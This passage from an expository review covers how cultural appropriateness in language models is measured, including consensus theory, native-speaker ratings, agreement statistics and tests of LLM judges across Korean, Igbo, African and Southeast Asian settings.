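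For example, suppose one person knows the answers to 80% of true-or-false questions, another knows 20%, and both guess the rest. The first will be right 90% of the time and the second 60%. If the correct answer is "true", the chance that both say "true" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it is "false", the chance that both say "true" is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. So if "true" and "false" were equally likely beforehand and both people say "true", the probability that they are right is 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or 93%. If they disagree, the probability that the better-informed person is right is 86%.

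Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Without the answer key, they estimated how much each student knew, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the estimates made from the key. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on a question about the film *Spartacus*, because most students wrongly believed its star was called Burton.

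Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied a version of the theory to language models. It has five steps:

1. Put the survey answers in a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two respondents' answers.
3. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible (the first eigenvector of the table of correlations). It assigns each respondent a number, v, which is large for those who fit the shared pattern closely.
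4. Turn that number into a competence score, c = |v| ÷ Q99, where Q99 is the 99th percentile of the respondents' values of |v|. This puts scores on a scale from about 0 to 1 whatever the number of respondents.
5. Calculate the consensus answer to each question as an average weighted by competence.

"Competence" here means agreement with the group, not the ability to adapt during a conversation. Suppose four people rate how necessary honorifics are with an older colleague, from 1 to 5. They answer 5, 5, 5 and 1, and their competence scores from the whole survey are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The ordinary average is 4.0, but the average weighted by competence is 4.73, which rounds to 5, so the dissenter has almost no influence. Giving dissenters less weight makes sense for the rules of tennis, where they are probably mistaken, but a dissenter on honorifics may know what the others expect and think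 it old-fashioned.

Pothugunta and Lalor compared World Values Survey answers from 10 countries on 12 topics with answers from ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, which were told to answer as someone from each country. Some models scored higher than the human average on some topics, though people scored higher than every model on social values and norms. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score means close agreement with the majority and should not be read as better cultural knowledge. A model that scores higher than the average Japanese respondent, for example, has only given more conventional answers.

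The study also compared the models' consensus with the human one. On corruption, the two matched on 80% of questions in the five more ethnically diverse countries and 88% in the five less diverse ones. On science and technology, they matched on 36% and 48%. On both topics, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Part of this agreement may come from the study's design. The theory assumes that respondents answer independently, but the 60 sets of model answers for each country came from ten models given six prompts each. A similar problem affects *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), in which one model played four people from each country, and the four agreed enough to pass a standard consensus check in all 20 countries.

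That check compares the strongest pattern of agreement with the next strongest. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study of food preferences, required the first to be at least three times as strong, and applied the check to urban and rural residents separately and together. But the ratio alone can miss a community divided into two camps. If the camps give opposite answers to every question, a single pattern explains all the answers, with positive values of v for one camp and negative values for the other. Romney and colleagues therefore also required all the values to be positive. The formula in step 4 removes the minus signs, so as written it could give both camps high competence scores and produce a consensus halfway between them that nobody holds. For groups without a single consensus, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023)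 builds on an existing version of the theory that allows several consensus answers.

### Matching the standard to the use

Consensus theory is most useful before a test is written, for finding which questions have a shared answer. Researchers should check each topic separately. In a Guatemalan town, Romney and colleagues found strong consensus on which diseases were contagious, while earlier work with the same data had found less agreement on which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. If people know about 70% of the answers on average, nine people are enough to determine the answers to at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. The theory is much less suitable for ranking models, because models would score higher for giving conventional answers.

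The average member is a reasonable standard when nearly everyone agrees, as with *mano*, or when a model has to choose a default because the user has revealed nothing about themselves. The average should come from a large survey, and the user's own preferences should override it once they are known.

A set of accepted replies is the best standard for scoring the style of a conversational reply, since people can accept several ways of apologising without agreeing on a favourite. Building the set requires many more than three annotators per country, and a divided community needs a separate set for each group.

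When a question divides a community, researchers can also test whether a model's answers reflect that division. Borah and colleagues had six models answer as different people, then measured whether each model's answers varied more on the questions that divided human participants more. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini, which was also the best at choosing the majority's answer. A test that counted only majority answers would have ranked it first without showing how weakly the variation in its answers tracked human disagreement.

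## Ratings of replies by native speakers

A set of accepted replies only helps if someone has written the replies in advance. When a model writes its own, researchers usually ask native speakers to read each reply and score it. Xia and colleagues did this in Turkish, Japanese and Cantonese in a study from November 2025, and their procedure shows the usual steps:

1. Native speakers wrote the user's side of 15 short scenarios in each language, with the slang, honorifics and mixing of languages that real users bring. One Cantonese scenario contains a joke that depends on wordplay.
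2. The researchers gave each model the conversation so far and had it write the assistant's next turn. Every model saw the same earlier turns.
3. Three native speakers per language, all with a background in linguistics or translation, read the conversation and the new turn without knowing which model had written it. They had detailed guidelines and had practised on a few examples.
4. Each rater scored the reply from 1 to 5 and could add comments. The raters discussed large disagreements, and the researchers averaged the scores.

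This design makes models easy to compare, but because every model gets the same earlier turns, it tests a single reply and not how a model adapts to the consequences of its previous one. The researchers also set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which produces one repeatable reply per scenario. In ordinary use replies vary, and a model that usually gets the honorifics right may sometimes get them wrong. The raters gave each dialogue a single overall score for appropriateness and helpfulness, so a perfectly polite reply that didn't supply a usable apology could lose points for reasons unrelated to culture.

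### What the raters found

Xia and colleagues tested seven models and reported cultural appropriateness for three groups of them. The last column below shows the average fluency score that the raters gave the same models on the study's other tasks (answering questions, summarising and translating).

| Models | Cultural appropriateness in dialogue | Fluency on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (proprietary) | about 4.5 | 4.6 |
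| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2 (large, open-weight) | about 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, Mistral 7B Instruct (small, open-weight) | 2 to 2.5 | 3.0 |

All seven models date from 2023 and 2024 and have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to the replies a user would get today. The main finding is the ranking of the groups, with the large proprietary models first, though it is unclear from the study whether size, training data or tuning put them ahead.

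The models rank in the same order on fluency, and the appropriateness ratings probably partly measure language ability, since a reply in broken Japanese can hardly be polite. But the small models scored 0.5 to 1 point lower on appropriateness than on fluency, while the proprietary models scored almost the same on both. This comparison is rough because the fluency scores come from different tasks.

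The raters' comments help explain the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made few factual errors and mostly lost points for being too formal or wordy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was occasionally blunt in sensitive Turkish conversations. When asked for an apology to a grandmother, GPT-4 used respectful phrasing, while the raters found Llama 3.1's informal answer impolite. Llama 3.1 also mixed Mandarin words into a Cantonese recipe. Claude wrote the recipe in more formal Chinese, and GPT-4o used colloquial Cantonese with the right cooking terms. Llama 2 13B used casual speech in a formal Japanese situation, and Mistral 7B often failed to give a relevant answer.

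These errors vary widely, from misjudging a relationship, such as being too formal with a grandmother, to using the wrong language, such as answering a Cantonese speaker partly in Mandarin.

### What 45 scenarios can show

Xia and colleagues report the appropriateness scores only as averages over all three languages, without margins of error. They also don't report how much a model's scores vary from scenario to scenario. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over n scenarios has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √n. About 95% of the time, that average will fall within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get over a very large number of similar scenarios. This margin is ±0.40 with 15 scenarios and ±0.23 with 45.

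A comparison of two models has to allow for the uncertainty in both:

margin for a difference = 1.96 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here s is the standard deviation. With s = 0.8, the margin is ±0.57 for 15 scenarios and ±0.33 for 45.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.8 may be too low. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which has a much larger collection of ratings, reports 1.17 for its closest equivalent to cultural appropriateness, also on a scale from 1 to 5. That figure pools several models and many languages, so it probably overstates the variation for one model. Using it as a cautious alternative raises the margins to ±0.84 and ±0.48.

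| Difference between two models | 15 scenarios, s = 0.8 | 45 scenarios, s = 0.8 | 15 scenarios, s = 1.17 | 45 scenarios, s = 1.17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 (proprietary against large open-weight) | survives | survives | does not | survives |
| 1.3 (large open-weight against small, at its narrowest) | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| 0.2 (for example, two proprietary models) | does not | does not | does not | does not |

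So the proprietary models' lead over the large open-weight ones is probably not due to which 45 scenarios the researchers used. The study has too few scenarios to rank the models within the top group. Even with s = 0.8, reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 123 scenarios.

It is much less clear whether the lead holds in each language. The columns for 15 scenarios assume that the gap in any one language equals the overall average of 0.7, but gaps of 0.3 in Turkish, 0.2 in Japanese and 1.6 in Cantonese would give the same average. Differences like these are plausible, because on factual questions in the same study, Llama 3.1 trailed GPT-4o by 7 percentage points in Turkish and in Japanese but by 18 in Cantonese.

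Because every model answered the same scenarios, researchers can compare two models more precisely by subtracting one's score from the other's on each scenario. This removes shared effects, such as a difficult joke that lowers every model's score. If two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the margin for 15 scenarios would fall from 0.57 to 0.40. This calculation needs each model's score on each scenario, because averages don't show how the scores are correlated.

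The raters' average correlation of 0.76 is also weaker evidence of agreement about the top group than it seems. The replies came from models ranging from very weak to very strong, and raters can easily agree that an irrelevant answer from Mistral 7B is worse than a good one from GPT-4. Their correlation would probably have been lower if they had seen only the three proprietary models. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a scorer, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the human scores, which the wide range of models may also have raised.

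### Rating whole dialogues

A different approach is to have the model write both sides of a conversation. *SEADIALOGUES* (Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues, August 2025) contains 32,000 such dialogues in eight Southeast Asian languages. The researchers started from 300 scenario templates with gaps for local details, so a template about a family trip could become a conversation about the rice paddies of Ubud. They used a table of linked details to keep the combinations sensible, for example by pairing the Thai festival of Songkran with Thai dishes. Each prompt contained two scenarios, two characters and an instruction to write a polite conversation with honorifics.

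Human raters scored dialogues in four of the languages. There were three raters per language, whom the researchers found through their own contacts. They rated cultural relevance from 0 to 3:

| Model | Indonesian | Javanese | Minangkabau | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (proprietary) | 2.30 | 2.22 | 2.17 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o mini (proprietary) | 2.11 | 2.23 | 2.16 | 1.42 |
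| Aya Expanse 8B (open-weight) | 2.02 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 1.95 | 0.36 | 1.88 | 1.37 |

The proprietary models were ahead again, but their lead varied by language. Aya, a small model built for multilingual use, nearly matched them in Minangkabau but fell far behind in Thai. Raters found Aya's dialogues the most engaging among the four models in every language except Thai. These are older models, as in the Turkish, Japanese and Cantonese study.

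Some of the differences are far too small to be meaningful. The standard deviations of the scores underlying this table run from 0.80 to 1.29, which is large on a scale that spans only three points. With a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing the top three models in Minangkabau, whose scores are 0.02 apart, would take about 19,000 dialogues per model. The gap between Llama and the others in Javanese is large enough to be convincing without a calculation.

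The scale measures how much correct cultural content a dialogue includes. This is useful for a dataset meant to be rich in local detail, but it isn't the same as measuring whether a dialogue fits the norms of the person one is talking to. A score of 3 means that the dialogue is culturally correct throughout, 2 that it has some inaccuracies or lacks depth, 1 that it contains inaccuracies or stereotypes and does not fit the culture, and 0 that it has no cultural aspect. A conversation full of stereotypes therefore scores higher than one that never mentions culture, although most people would rather read the second. The apology to the grandmother might score 0, since it contains no festivals, dishes or place names.

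Raters can evidently distinguish cultural relevance from fluency when they score the two separately and the criteria are different enough. In Javanese, Aya scored 1.93 for cultural relevance but 1.09 for fluency, on a scale where 1 is the lowest score.

### Detailed instructions and pairs of replies

*MENLO*, from September 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to make such ratings consistent. It covers 47 language varieties, counting Brazilian and European Portuguese, for example, as two. Whitehouse and colleagues ask whether a reply is as good as a native speaker's in four respects: fluency, tone, localized tone and localized factuality. Localized tone, which includes politeness, humour and the use of local expressions, is the closest to cultural appropriateness.

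In a pilot, the researchers rated replies for localized tone in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, which they speak, but struggled to agree. They then rewrote the prompts and the guidelines. The new guidelines break each quality into visible signs and describe all five scores. For politeness, a reply scores 1 if its formality doesn't suit the context and 5 if its tone suits the context perfectly. For localized factuality, the lowest score covers replies that explain basic local knowledge to locals in an exoticising way, a mistake that a simple fact-check would miss.

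The annotators were also chosen more carefully. They had to pass a screening test and come from the region where people speak the variety. One or two expert annotators per language gave them feedback. At least three people then rated each pair of replies, for a total of 81,014 ratings across 6,423 prompts.

After these changes, ratings for localized tone in the five pilot languages were within one point of each other 84% of the time, up from 75%, although in Italian the figure fell from 79% to 71%. This measure is lenient, since two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

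The paper's main measure of agreement is stricter. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters actually show with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Unlike Spearman's correlation, it falls if one rater is always a point stricter than another. Whitehouse and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.84. Their alpha for localized tone is 0.83, which would be very high for such a subjective quality.

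That figure may overstate how much the raters agreed. Across all 47 varieties, 82% of pairs of ratings for localized tone were within one point of each other, and the rest differed by two points or more. With a standard deviation of 1.17, the usual formula for numerical scores would give an alpha of at most about 0.74, which would still be respectable. The researchers may have used a version of alpha that measures distance differently, or calculated it from a different selection of ratings.

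The prompts are weaker than the ratings. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote templates in English and had native speakers translate and adapt them, which keeps the prompts comparable across languages. But some templates contain questions a visitor would ask, such as how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country, or questions about a stay with a host family. The researchers acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how native speakers talk. Xia and colleagues had native speakers write the user's turns, but for only 45 scenarios.

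### What pairwise comparison changes

Raters for *MENLO* saw two replies to the same prompt side by side, in random order, and scored both from 1 to 5. Each pair therefore yields a preference as well as two scores.

A strict rater may score two apologies much lower than a generous rater does, but both may still prefer the same one. When the same people rate every model, averaging already cancels most of this difference in strictness. Comparing replies in pairs still helps, because a rater's standard has no time to drift between the two replies and small differences are easier to notice. This matters most for good models, whose scores are all close to 5. Two apologies can both deserve a 5 even if one is clearly warmer.

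A preference between two replies doesn't show whether the preferred one is good, since both could be offensive. Asking raters to score each reply as well solves this, but they may score a decent apology too highly because it appears next to a rude one. Whitehouse and colleagues found a large benefit from showing pairs to language models acting as judges, but they did not run the same comparison on people, so it is unknown how much showing pairs improves human ratings.

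Preferences can also show that some replies got worse even when the average score rose. Whitehouse and colleagues used their ratings to help improve a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, and then had people in ten languages compare its replies from before and after this training. The average score rose from 3.31 to 3.67. Raters preferred the new reply 56% of the time and the old one 35% of the time, and the rest were ties. The training helped overall, but it seems to have made replies worse in about a third of the comparisons.

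Comparing pairs of replies still requires many scenarios. If two models are equally good, each should win about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. For a difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, one model has to win at least 12 of 15 such comparisons, or 30 of 45.

### When raters agree no more than chance

Raters can agree much less than they did in these studies. *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings in 11 African languages. The raters judged human translations of sentences from an English reasoning test, not replies by models. Two freelancers from the website Upwork rated each sentence, first for translation quality and then for whether a typical native speaker could find it "strange, incoherent, or disrespectful".

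At first sight they agreed better on the second question. The two ratings matched for 69% of sentences on quality and 76% on appropriateness. But most sentences were ordinary, and raters who call nearly everything ordinary will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Across all 11 languages, raters agreed on appropriateness 76% of the time, barely more than the roughly 75% expected by chance. Alhanai and colleagues describe kappa for appropriateness as very low, even in languages where the raters agreed to some extent on quality. Agreement on quality wasn't strong either. Its highest kappa in any language was 0.211, for Shona.

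In Afrikaans, raters marked 703 of the 3,674 sentences as strange in the first set of ratings and 468 in the second. Only 85 sentences were marked both times, and choosing the same numbers at random would have given an overlap of about 90. The low kappa therefore isn't entirely explained by one answer being very common, which can make kappa misleadingly low.

Raters disagreed partly because the question combines three complaints, and a sentence can be strange without being disrespectful. In one of the Sesotho sentences that failed, Cynthia had to pee after one large coffee. Some people would find that rude and others unremarkable, and the instructions did not specify which reaction should count. Alhanai and colleagues also suspect that their raters were sensitive to different aspects of appropriateness.

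The labels may still contain some information. The researchers counted a sentence as appropriate only if both raters found it typical and neither thought the translation completely wrong. GPT-4o did better on these sentences than on the inappropriate ones, and the gap was on average 3 percentage points larger than for the same sentences in English. But this difference between the gaps ranged from −2.3 points in Igbo to 15.6 in Sepedi, and the paper includes no significance tests.

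The guidelines and screening in *MENLO* surely contributed to its much higher agreement, as the pilot suggests. Its material was also easier to agree on, because replies from models vary widely in quality, while most of the translated sentences were unobjectionable.

| Study | What the raters judged | Who they were | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xia and colleagues | The next turn in 15 scenarios per language, in 3 languages | 3 per language, with a background in linguistics or translation | 1 to 5 |
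| Al Kautsar and colleagues | Whole dialogues in 4 languages | 3 per language, found through the researchers' contacts | 0 to 3 for cultural relevance |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Pairs of replies to 6,423 prompts in 47 varieties | At least 3 per pair, from the region and screened | 1 to 5 for each reply |
| Alhanai and colleagues | 3,674 translated sentences in each of 11 languages | 2 per sentence, hired on Upwork | Typical, not sure, strange, or not understood |

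None of these groups is a representative sample of a community. Linguists and translators may notice a small error in register that other speakers would ignore, and a researcher's contacts may be younger or better educated than most speakers. Alhanai and colleagues could not always find experienced translators, and the people they hired spoke different dialects.

Adding scenarios does not reduce the error caused by differences in raters' strictness. If strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of three raters has a standard error of 0.29 from this source alone, whether they score 15 scenarios or 1,500. Most of this error cancels when the same three people compare two models, but it remains when someone compares a Turkish score with a Japanese one, since each language has its own raters, or claims that a model's replies would earn 4.5 from Turkish speakers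 in general.

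## Language models as judges of cultural appropriateness

Native speakers have to rate a new set of replies for each model tested. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the replies of other models. A judge is cheap and fast, but it learned about cultural norms from much the same kind of text as the models it scores, so it may share their mistakes.

### Giving the judge a rubric

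Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, test Korean assistants for cars, and their judge's prompt has the usual parts:

1. A role and some background. The judge is to act as a professional evaluator, and it gets the facts that the assistant had, such as the car's location and the weather.
2. The criteria. For the formal style of speech, for example, the rubric lists acceptable verb endings and fails the whole reply if one sentence uses another style.
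3. The conversation so far, the reply to score, and a reference answer that the judge should treat only as a guide.
4. The output format. The judge writes out its reasoning and gives a yes or no for each criterion, except conciseness, which it scores from 1 to 3.

Researchers check a judge by having people score a sample of replies and then running the judge on the same sample. Jeong and colleagues used 803 items, each with three annotators, and took the majority's answer as correct. Before that, in a first round of human rating with 1,908 items, they traced disagreements on 696 to unclear definitions, so they dropped the affected items, clarified the guidelines and ran a second round. Even then, people agreed much more about verb forms than about whether the assistant had handled an unclear request well. Agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for three or more raters,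 was 0.65 to 0.95 for verb forms but 0.33 for unclear requests, which is too low to provide a firm standard for checking a judge.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose a person and a judge each score 100 replies from 0 to 2 for the accuracy of their cultural content, and most of the replies are bad. In this invented example, the person gives 96 of them a 0:

| | Judge gives 0 | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Total |
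| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person gives 0 | 57 | 27 | 12 | 96 |
| Person gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person gives 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Exact agreement is the share of replies that both raters score the same, here 57 + 1 + 2 = 60%. Agreement within one point also counts the 28 replies whose scores differ by one, which brings the total to 88%.

Calculating Cohen's kappa also requires the agreement expected by chance. If the two scored independently but used each score as often as they do in the table, they would agree on 0.96 × 0.57 + 0.02 × 0.28 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 55.6% of replies. So kappa is (0.60 − 0.556) ÷ (1 − 0.556) = 0.10.

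Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike. Weighted kappa gives larger ones more weight:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

If a two-point mismatch counts double, the observed disagreement per reply is (28 × 1 + 12 × 2) ÷ 100 = 0.52. The disagreement expected by chance is 0.60, so weighted kappa is 0.13.

It helps to compare this judge with one that gives every reply a 0 without reading it:

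| | Judge in the example | Judge that always gives 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 60% | 96% |
| Agreement within one point | 88% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mean score (the person's is 0.06) | 0.58 | 0 |

The useless judge wins on both kinds of raw agreement. Only kappa gives it the zero it deserves.

### Answers about Igbo culture

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found nearly the same pattern in a study from October 2026. They asked eight models 59 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The models had to explain their answers in two to four sentences, so these are short answers and not dialogue. One native speaker, a linguist, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on four criteria:

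- epistemic fidelity, or whether the content is accurate and specific to the culture
- representational richness, or how much depth and nuance it has
- linguistic quality, or fluency and grammar
- pragmatic proficiency, or whether the answer fits the situation

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, since succeeded by newer models, then judged the answers of the other seven models. The researchers left out Gemini's own answers in case it favoured them. This left 1,238 answers with both a human score and a Gemini score.

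| Criterion | Exact agreement | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation | Human mean | Judge mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic fidelity | 59.8% | 87.5% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness | 59.9% | 92.2% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Linguistic quality | 90.9% | 97.3% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 22.1% | 98.1% | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.56 |

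On epistemic fidelity, Gemini's score was within one point of the human score for 87.5% of answers, but a judge that always gave 0 would have done better, both on this measure and on exact agreement. The human mean was 0.054, or about 67 points in total across 1,238 answers, so at least 94% of the answers must have scored 0.

The low kappa would be weak evidence by itself, because nearly all the human scores are 0. The difference in means is stronger evidence, because the judge gave about ten times as many points as the linguist did. The judge probably lacked the knowledge needed to answer the questions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered them itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully correct.

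The pattern is reversed for pragmatic proficiency. The judge and the linguist rarely gave the same score, but they ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.88. The judge's scores were about 0.8 points higher. However, the criterion seems to have measured little besides fluency. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average for pragmatic proficiency is about half that for linguistic quality, and the judge's averages for the two criteria are almost equal. The correlation may therefore reflect the same agreement on fluency, in which case it doesn't show that the judge can rank models by pragmatic proficiency.

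Even on fluency, the judge and the linguist agreed partly because some answers were easy to score. The two smallest models often broke down when the question was in Igbo, sometimes repeating one word over and over, and any judge can tell that from a proper sentence. The judge and the linguist also gave every answer from GPT-4o mini full marks for language, which is little evidence of whether the judge could rank several fluent models.

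Relying on the judge would also have produced a clear ranking on content, which the human scores don't support. The judge scored GPT-OSS 120B at 1.11 on epistemic fidelity, well ahead of the next model at 0.67. The linguist scored it at 0.07, slightly behind AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages, at 0.10. That difference is about five points in total over 177 answers each, so the human scores don't clearly establish a winner.

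All of these comparisons rest on one linguist's scores, which were identical for fidelity and richness on every answer. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, but an accurate answer can still lack richness, and a second annotator might have scored the two qualities differently. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to choose the lower score when unsure. That strictness may explain some of the gap between the human's and the judge's scores, and the researchers plan to test this in a study with two annotators.

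### Finding errors in long replies

A single score doesn't show which mistakes a judge missed. *JuICE*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether judges can find the exact words that native speakers object to. It uses 1,050 replies of up to 400 words, written by three models from 2025. The replies are stories, creative ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Some are in English and some in the country's main language, giving seven combinations of country and language. Each reply answers a single request, so *JuICE* doesn't test extended conversation either.

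The researchers used another model to correct the grammar, so that small slips wouldn't dominate, and then collected errors in two stages:

1. Two native speakers independently highlighted each span (a stretch of text) that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, explained the problem and rated how serious it was. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same.
2. If a person had marked a span, the other native speaker checked it. If a model had marked it, both native speakers did. The researchers kept only the spans that every checker accepted.

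The 44 native speakers and two models found 7,470 errors, about seven per reply. The researchers call errors "thin" if they are on the surface or easy to verify, and "thick" if recognising them takes a feel for the culture, much as *CURE* uses the terms. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those that Gemini found and 24.0% of those that GPT-5.1 found.

The researchers then gave the replies to other judges and asked them to mark the errors. A judge's span counted as a match if it overlapped enough with a span in the collection: the words in both spans had to exceed 20% of the words in either. Precision is the share of a judge's spans that match, recall is the share of the collected errors that the judge finds, and F1 combines the two:

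F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

These were current models in May 2026, though the strongest now have successors. The first two may have had an advantage, because earlier models from the same families helped build the collection. No judge had a recall above 0.48 on the errors that people had found.

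Recall depended heavily on the kind of error. The last column gives the range for the six judges with the highest F1.

| Error | Example | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit linguistic error (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation (thick) | Treating the scent of jasmine as peaceful in a Javanese setting, where it suggests spirits and death | 0.25–0.55 |
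| Specificity (thick) | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as another name for Islamic study | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing context (thick) | Listing Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 0.19–0.31 |

Looking facts up doesn't solve this. In the same study, a method that extracts cultural claims from a reply and checks them with a web search had an F1 of only 0.12. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim but annotators had marked the words around it as an error. For example, one reply correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but used it as if it were specifically about mourning the dead.

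Describing the error types in the prompt, with examples, helped a little. Gemma's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found noticeably more of the thick cultural errors, but it raised so many more false alarms that its F1 fell slightly.

An F1 of 0.51 is low, but native speakers also miss errors. In the first stage, they marked an average of 2.26 errors per reply, less than a third of the roughly seven in the finished collection. People and models evidently noticed different errors. Native speakers also accepted errors marked by models more often (84% to 93%, depending on the model and setting) than errors marked by each other (64% to 87%). Models may mark errors that are more clear-cut, or their confident written explanations may persuade people. Either way, *JuICE* makes a better case for using model judges alongside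 native speakers than for using either alone.

The choice of statistic also matters in the version of the study where the judge only has to decide whether a sentence contains an error. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones. The published figures imply that only about 18% of the sentences contained an error, so a judge that never found one would have been right about 82% of the time.

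The collection relies on a narrow group of annotators. Most came from universities, 80% of the Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Comparing results between countries is also risky. Judges did best on Bengali replies and worst on American ones, but the Bengali replies contained many language mistakes, which are easier to find than cultural ones.

### Stories for five African communities

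A language model judge that does well in one community may fail in another, even within the same country. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) compared language model judges with people from five African communities on 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, each with four short frames. The stories were not dialogue, and the pictures counted towards the score. The Mozambican stories were in Portuguese and the rest were in English.

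Nineteen people from the communities practised on 20 stories and then scored about 40 from their own community on a scale of 0 to 100. Five language model judges (Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) used the same scale. The researchers ran each judge three times and averaged its scores. The table shows how closely the people agreed with each other, measured by the intraclass correlation, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, falls if one rater is always stricter than the others. It also shows the range of the five judges' correlations with the people's average scores.

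| Community | People | Agreement among people | Judges' correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With about 40 stories, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 0.6.

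Noisy human scores don't seem to be the main reason. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did. An average of two people's scores is noisier than an average of six, but at this level of agreement, that would only lower a true correlation of 0.9 to about 0.78.

The Luo and Kikuyu results are the most useful to compare, because both communities are Kenyan and both sets of stories were in English. Someone who validated a judge "for Kenya" with Luo raters would have trusted it too much on Kikuyu stories.

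The judges also scored some communities' stories much higher or lower than the human raters did, which the correlations don't show. The Xichangana raters gave their stories 24.5 on average, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. The raters had noticed Brazilian phrases in the Portuguese and a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which one rater called disrespectful. On Kikuyu stories, Kimi and GPT-5.5 scored 14 to 16 points lower than the raters did. A researcher could correct for these differences, but would need a separate correction for each of the five communities, based on human scores collected there.

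### Checking Korean verb endings

Korean speakers express much of their politeness in the verb ending that closes a sentence. Jeong and colleagues tested three of the language's six traditional speech levels. "Go" is *gamnida* in the formal *hapsyo* style, *gayo* in the polite everyday *haeyo* style, and *ga* in the casual *hae* style, which is used with family and close friends. A carmaker might want *hapsyo* for safety alerts and *haeyo* for directions. Each test assigns a level, and a reply passes only if every sentence uses it.

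Judges often failed to tell *hapsyo* from *haeyo*, probably because both are polite. The repair puts a simple program in front of the judge:

1. A small model splits the reply into sentences.
2. The program compares the end of each sentence with a short list of typical endings, such as *yo* for *haeyo* and *da*, *kka* or *o* for *hapsyo*.
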